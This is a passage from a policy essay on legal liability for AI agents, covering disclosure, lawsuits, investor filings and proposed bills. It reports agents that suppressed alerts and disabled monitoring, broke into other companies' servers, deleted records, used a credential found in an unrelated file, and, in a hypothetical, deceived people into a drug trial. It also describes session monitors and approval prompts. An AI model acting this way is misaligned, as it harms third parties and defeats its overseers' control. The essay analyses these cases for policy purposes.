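OpenAI published the report anyway, so the fear of creating evidence did not win in this case. It may have won in others.

### Deciding what to disclose

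On 4 September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already described, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

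A day is very fast, and embarrassment seems to have been the reason. Nobody had sued over the wiki, and its owner's losses were presumably small. Publicity can therefore get developers to respond to harms that are too minor or scattered for anyone to take to court, as long as somebody finds them.

In his suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, which should make it riskier for developers to hide them. But Boone notes that the case also draws on OpenAI's October report that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and on its later published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. That may discourage other developers from publishing such research.

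Legal claims over misleading statements have another weakness as a way to reduce harm. A developer can avoid them by making its agents as safe as it promised, but it is much cheaper to promise less.

### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, US securities law required it to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic disclosed that it could face claims from customers and users over the acts of rogue agents and that it considers the legal framework uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The main open questions listed in its prospectus include whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when an agent can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it.

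Anthropic warned investors that the caps on what it owes customers may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It gave deleted data and financial transactions as examples of actions that may be difficult to reverse. The company apparently doesn't believe that its terms of service have solved the problem, and it is right about strangers like the courier company.

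A prospectus is poor evidence of how worried a company is, though, because shareholders can sue over risks it left out, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list them all. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's public filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The difference may partly reflect greater danger and partly greater candour, and Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company. Listing these risks helps protect Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits, but it doesn't reduce the chance that an agent will harm someone.

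Anthropic also lists the risk that a serious accident with another company's AI could damage its own business by causing a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This gives it some interest in its rivals' safety, a little like nuclear operators who have to help pay for each other's accidents, but Anthropic has no right to inspect its rivals.

### The longer record of chatbots

Chatbot makers have faced claims for two years, long enough to establish the order in which the lawsuits and the companies' changes came. These suits are an imperfect guide to autonomous agents, because they concern children's safety more than autonomy, and chatbots can't take actions such as deleting a storage volume.

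| Date | Lawsuit, inquiry or law | Developer's change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues the maker of Character.AI over her son's death | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | |
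| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sue OpenAI over his suicide | |
| 2 September 2025 | | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies about companion chatbots | |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches the controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | |
| 28 October 2025 | US senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
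| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT | |

Character.AI responded to a year of lawsuits by adding warnings, filters and a more restricted model for teenagers. It banned under-18s from chatting with its characters only after regulators and legislators had become involved. The ban took effect in November 2025, though under-18s could still make videos and stories with the characters. It is the clearest case of a developer reducing its activity level instead of taking more care.

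The ban must have prevented some harmful conversations, at least among teenagers who didn't lie about their age, but it also ended many harmless ones. Nobody has measured whether fewer teenagers came to harm or whether they moved to other chatbots with weaker protections. The ban cost the company fairly little, because minors were less than a tenth of its users by its own count. DuPont made a similar calculation when it stopped supplying material for implants.

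OpenAI's parental controls are closer to defensive design. A parent can link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. Linked accounts also get stricter content filters. These controls could save a life, but the parent has to know about them, the teenager has to accept the link, and the teenager can avoid them by opening another account. They also make it easier for OpenAI to argue that a parent should have done more. A stricter default for every user who appears to be a minor would not depend on parents, though it would sometimes restrict adults by mistake.

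The controls did not prevent lawsuits against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's page about them in its first footnote, which is attached to an opening paragraph that reads, in full, "Not so." According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida is asking a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to limit the data it collects from minors. By mid-November 2026, at least eight states had sued over the chatbot. An advertised safety feature can thus become evidence against a company if it works less well than advertised.

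### Refusals, pauses and approvals

If liability were making agents over-cautious, they would be expected to refuse more harmless tasks and ask for permission more often. Researchers can measure needless refusals in chatbots by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. An equivalent test for agents would give each new version harmless tasks that look destructive, such as emptying a folder of temporary files. Comparing results from before and after the 2026 lawsuits would show whether agents became more cautious, but there don't seem to be any good figures of this kind yet.

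The changes in approval prompts suggest the opposite. Anthropic made automatic checks the default in Claude Code in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, so most users now see fewer requests for permission. A developer that cared only about its defence in court would probably have kept the step that records the user's consent. Anthropic's own study had already suggested that this step did little for safety.

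OpenAI has described a similar system for long-running agents. A monitor follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. If it detects something suspicious, it pauses the agent and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the agent continue. When OpenAI replayed some internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

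This should work better than constant prompts because users who rarely see an alert may take it more seriously, but how much better is uncertain. If users let the agent proceed five times out of six, as Anthropic's testers did even early in a session, most of the protection has to come from the system blocking actions outright.

OpenAI uses AI models to review agents' actions, but its terms still require users to review what their agents do.

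For agents, the publicly visible changes are mostly real precautions, with some defensive clauses and little sign of excessive caution. This judgment is based on a few companies over a few months. It is also skewed toward precautions, because developers announce new safeguards but seldom announce products that their lawyers persuaded them not to build.

### Why the dates don't reveal the cause

The timing in the chatbot table doesn't prove that lawsuits made companies act. OpenAI promised parental controls seven days after the Raine family sued, but a company can't design such a feature in a week. The attorneys general had also written the day before the suit, and newspapers had been reporting on teenagers and chatbots for months. The suit may have brought forward an announcement that was coming anyway. Similarly, Character.AI announced its ban a day after the senators' bill, but it almost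 certainly didn't make the decision overnight. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators.

OpenAI made its August changes before the suits were filed, so the suits can't have caused them, but the threat of suits could have. In Shavell's model, liability affects behavior through the prospect of being sued, and a developer that had just broken into another company's servers could know before any suit was filed that it might be sued. OpenAI also had a separate reason to act, because an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own safety policy, which committed the company to pause. Forlini quotes OpenAI as telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

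That statement should carry some weight but not too much. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to describe its improvements as long planned, because calling them new sounds like an admission that the old precautions were inadequate. Once it has been sued, it has a reason to describe them as new. OpenAI's reply to Bonta lists everything it has done "since the Hugging Face incident".

Liability, publicity and regulation also reinforce each other. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, takes credit for raising public awareness and drawing the government's attention to harmful chatbots. California's chatbot law also lets injured people sue. If a lawsuit leads to news coverage, then a law, then a safer product, it makes little sense to credit only one of them, but it still matters whether the product would have changed without the lawsuit.

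The comparisons that economists made for doctors and for polluting factories are difficult to make for AI agents, because a developer usually ships the same version everywhere, even when the law differs between states such as California and Nevada. Comparing OpenAI with rivals that California hasn't sued isn't enough either, since Anthropic, Google and Meta can all read the complaint and wonder whether they will be sued next.

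The EU's new product liability rules may provide a better test of whether liability changes what developers do, starting on 9 December 2026. The rules cover the loss of a family's photographs but not of a company's records. If developers then make deletions reversible in the household versions of their agents and leave the business versions unchanged, liability would be the most likely explanation.

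## Would the liability laws now proposed change what developers build?

The EU's new product liability rules start to apply in December 2026, but the United States has no comparable federal law on harm done by AI. Members of Congress and campaigners have drafted several proposals, which differ in whether a careful developer would still have to pay and in how easily victims could sue. A few would instead protect developers from lawsuits.

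### The Trump administration's case for lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. At the end of that month, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

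Lawsuits deter developers only if victims can win them, and the legal experts in Eastland's report doubt that current law is strong enough. Courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between the developer and the user. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find if nobody meant the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

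Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful at a Senate hearing described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already hold developers accountable, but he too urged Congress to adopt strict liability. If the administration wants lawsuits to take the place of regulation, Congress will probably need to make them easier to win.

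### Liability for careless or defective designs

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the text of the bill, classifies AI systems as products, which would end the dispute over whether software counts as a product. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

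For the last of these, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had taken "all possible care". But a victim who sues over a design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. If courts apply that requirement to the strict claim too, the result for the cloud-bill agent would be the same as under negligence. The requirement has an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define this term.

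The bill might change developers' behaviour more by increasing the number of claims. It would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a victim's rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. It would also let successful claimants recover their lawyers' fees and let groups of individuals sue together. In the cloud-bill example, the developer let its agent act freely when it expected to pay for less than 5% of the harm. Raising the share it expects to pay from 3% to 10% would improve safety more than refining the definition of "defective".

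The courier company might not benefit, though. The bill's findings mention harm to businesses and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but its enforcement section gives the right to sue only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court would have to decide whether a company could sue. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, has similar liability rules and expressly covers financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That would remove another of the courier company's obstacles, the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses.

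Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Giving an agent a login with too much access is neither, so the bill gives the retailer no new reason to restrict access, though a state negligence claim still could. The bill would give the retailer a new reason to choose its supplier carefully, because the retailer could have to pay for the harm if the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts. Start-ups with few assets would then find it harder to undercut developers that can pay for the harm they cause.

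Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The size of that setback depends heavily on how courts read the bill. It should discourage few useful agents if a good design protects the developer, but it will discourage many more if juries may call any agent that errs defective.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has written a model product liability law for states to adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Its most useful clause for agents, on human control, would have courts consider whether users could approve individual actions, had time to intervene, and could do so under realistic conditions. A control that is impractical to use would not by itself keep a design from being defective. An approval prompt that users click without reading would therefore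 give the developer of the cloud-bill agent little protection.

The model law would also void clauses that make customers cover the developer's liability, and it would require developers to keep logs and test results for six years. A court could hold missing records against the developer. Developers would therefore gain less by not looking for problems, although they could still run very few tests and record them well. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act takes a related approach for consumer agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require agents to keep records of what they do and users' authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable.

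### A crime of failing to limit hacking

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures against hacking. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be harder to hold liable, because it must have known that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

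This would settle much of the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in. Prosecutors would need to show only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against an ability it was deliberately testing, not that anyone there meant the agents to attack. The phrase "should have known" would also prevent a developer from protecting itself by never measuring how well its agents hack.

Murphy wants executives to face prison in some cases. That could influence even start-ups that can't pay damages, because their founders can still go to jail. It could also make developers too cautious, since insurance can't cover a prison sentence and nobody yet knows which precautions a court would call reasonable. A nervous developer might remove hacking skills from every agent it sells, even though security companies use those skills to find and fix flaws. Isolating its tests and checking who its customers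 are would prevent most of the harm without removing those skills.

Two other Republicans at the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, instead stressed the need to stay ahead of China, and Roll Call describes Hawley as at odds with much of the party and the White House.

The bill would do little about the cloud-bill agent, which deleted the courier company's records with a login that allowed deletion. It might do more about the agent at PocketOS, because that agent used a credential it found in an unrelated file.

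### Liability despite reasonable care

Even careful developers cannot prevent all harm. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in October 2026, would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

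If the proposed law's final text covers lost data, the courier company would no longer have to show what a careful developer would have done. The developer of the cloud-bill agent would choose the same setting as under a clear negligence rule, but it would stop selling the agent for shared storage and might withdraw it from small clinics.

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. A company that blasts rock must therefore pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it placed the charges carefully.

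Many strict liability claims have failed because care could have removed the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the yard's operator sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that careful handling of the car would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

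A developer would say the same about deleted files, since a delay or an archive prevents most of the damage. The argument for strict liability is stronger for the most capable models, because nobody knows how to guarantee what they will do. The "common use" problem also doesn't arise for those models if courts look at the right activity, which is training. Only a handful of companies train the models behind the AI agents that millions of people use.

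The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the institute's second model bill, which would declare the development of a frontier model ultra-hazardous if the model causes a catastrophe, rather than wait for courts to do so. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers that release a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

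The bill is less strict than the law on blasting, since a blaster must pay for even one broken window, while the bill adds nothing to what a developer owes for $900 million of damage. It would help the courier company only if the company's loss could be added to others, because the thresholds apply to the damage from a single event or over any 12 months. The bill also exempts deployers from its strict liability. A utility that connected an unsuitable agent to the power grid could still face an ordinary negligence claim, but only the developer would be strictly liable, even if it knew nothing about the grid.

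Strict liability has a more basic weakness here, because a catastrophe could leave even a large developer judgment-proof.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that an agent could have done something much worse. In one example, an AI system has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. Few people would volunteer, so it tricks or coerces people into taking part, and they fall ill. A court can compensate them, but a more capable system that was willing to deceive people in the same way could cause a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay or to sue. The punitive damages would cover the expected cost of such a disaster, and courts would award them even if nobody at the company had acted maliciously or recklessly.

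Suppose that a developer's agents break into other companies' systems ten times a year and do $1 million of harm each time. The flaw behind these break-ins also creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is

10 × $1 million = $10 million a year from the break-ins

$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million a year from the disaster

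A precaution costing $20 million a year would cut both risks by nine-tenths. Under ordinary damages, it would save the developer about $9 million, so the developer wouldn't take it. Weil's rule would spread the $100 million over the ten break-ins, adding $10 million to each award. The precaution would then save the developer $99 million, which is also its value to society, so the developer would take it.

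The difficulty is the 1 in 10,000. No record of past disasters exists from which to calculate it, and the award depends on it completely:

| Chance of the disaster each year | Expected cost per year | Punitive damages per break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |

If the true chance is one in a million, the precaution is worth only $9.9 million, and the developer should not spend $20 million on it. A jury that believed the chance was one in 10,000 would make the developer spend the money anyway. But ordinary damages in effect put the chance at zero, which is probably a worse estimate than the jury's for some systems.

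Developers could also train an agent to avoid small break-ins that someone would notice, which might save $99 million in damages and leave the trillion-dollar risk unchanged. Weil would adjust the award according to how much fixing the small harm reduces the large risk, but nobody can measure that well either.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Punishing a company for a disaster that hasn't happened seems even harder to justify under that rule. A fine set by a regulator might avoid some of these problems, but the regulator would need the same estimate.

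If the cloud-bill agent merely misjudged which files were waste, the extra damages should be close to zero, because such a mistake reveals little about the risk of catastrophe. Adding them anyway could easily make things worse, because a developer that expects to pay more than about 131% of the harm makes the agent ask before every step. Even accurate punitive damages can have this effect. Suppose the hidden risk doubled the harm from each setting. Asking only before irreversible steps would still be best for society, with a value of 7.5 against 5.6 for constant asking. But the developer would choose constant asking, because it receives only 30% of the agent's value and would pay for all the harm. Weil's rule therefore suits break-ins and deception much better than misjudgments about which files are waste.

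### Protection from lawsuits

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would reduce liability. Developers would be immune from civil suits over errors that their AI products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents explaining how they tested the model and how they intend it to behave, and tell professionals about known weaknesses. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. The reasoning is that professionals already owe their clients a duty of care and can check a tool's work if they know where it fails.

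Disclosure of this kind would be useful, and some developers would not provide it otherwise. But a developer could qualify for the bill's protection by describing a danger without removing it. If the same terms applied to IT managers, who fall outside the bill because they need no licence, the developer of the cloud-bill agent could publish an honest page about permanent deletions, let the agent act freely and owe nothing. Its best choice would be the same as with no liability. The IT manager would bear the blame, like the safety driver in the test car.

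A liability shield works better if the developer has to meet a safety standard to get it. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would originally have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Certification would appeal to the cloud-bill developer because it offers certainty. That developer couldn't predict what courts would consider careful, so it made its agent ask about every file the agent hadn't created. If a certifier had approved asking only before irreversible steps, the developer would have had no reason to add the extra prompts.

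The same certainty can keep a weak standard in place. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Accord argued that it should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, partly so they could introduce airbags gradually. The Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't sue Honda for choosing another permitted option.

Standards for AI agents would become outdated much faster. One written in early 2026 might well have required a person to approve each command, which was then normal for coding agents. By August, Anthropic had made automatic checks the default. A liability shield that required the older practice would have denied the company protection for improving its product.

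Legislators can limit the damage. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence in data-breach suits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework and adopt each revision within a year. Legislators could also presume that a certified developer was careful unless victims prove that it knew of a serious danger the standard had missed. The AI LEAD Act would give developers less protection than either approach. A product that broke a safety rule would automatically be defective with respect to the danger the rule addresses, while following the rule would count only as evidence in the developer's favour. Developers would still have a reason to improve, but they would be less sure when they had done enough.

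### How much state law would survive?

Most of the courier company's possible claims come from state law, so a federal law that overrides state law could weaken them even if it didn't mention damages. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft in June 2026 that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

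In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give victims stronger protection.

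Much depends on what counts as a state AI law. Blackburn's draft preserves "generally applicable law", including the common law, so an ordinary negligence claim would survive. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy is more at risk because it applies only to AI. So is a bill like the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502*, which would make developers liable for careless design. A federal law that also eliminated ordinary tort claims, without an equally strong replacement, would remove most of the lawsuits the administration says it wants to rely on.
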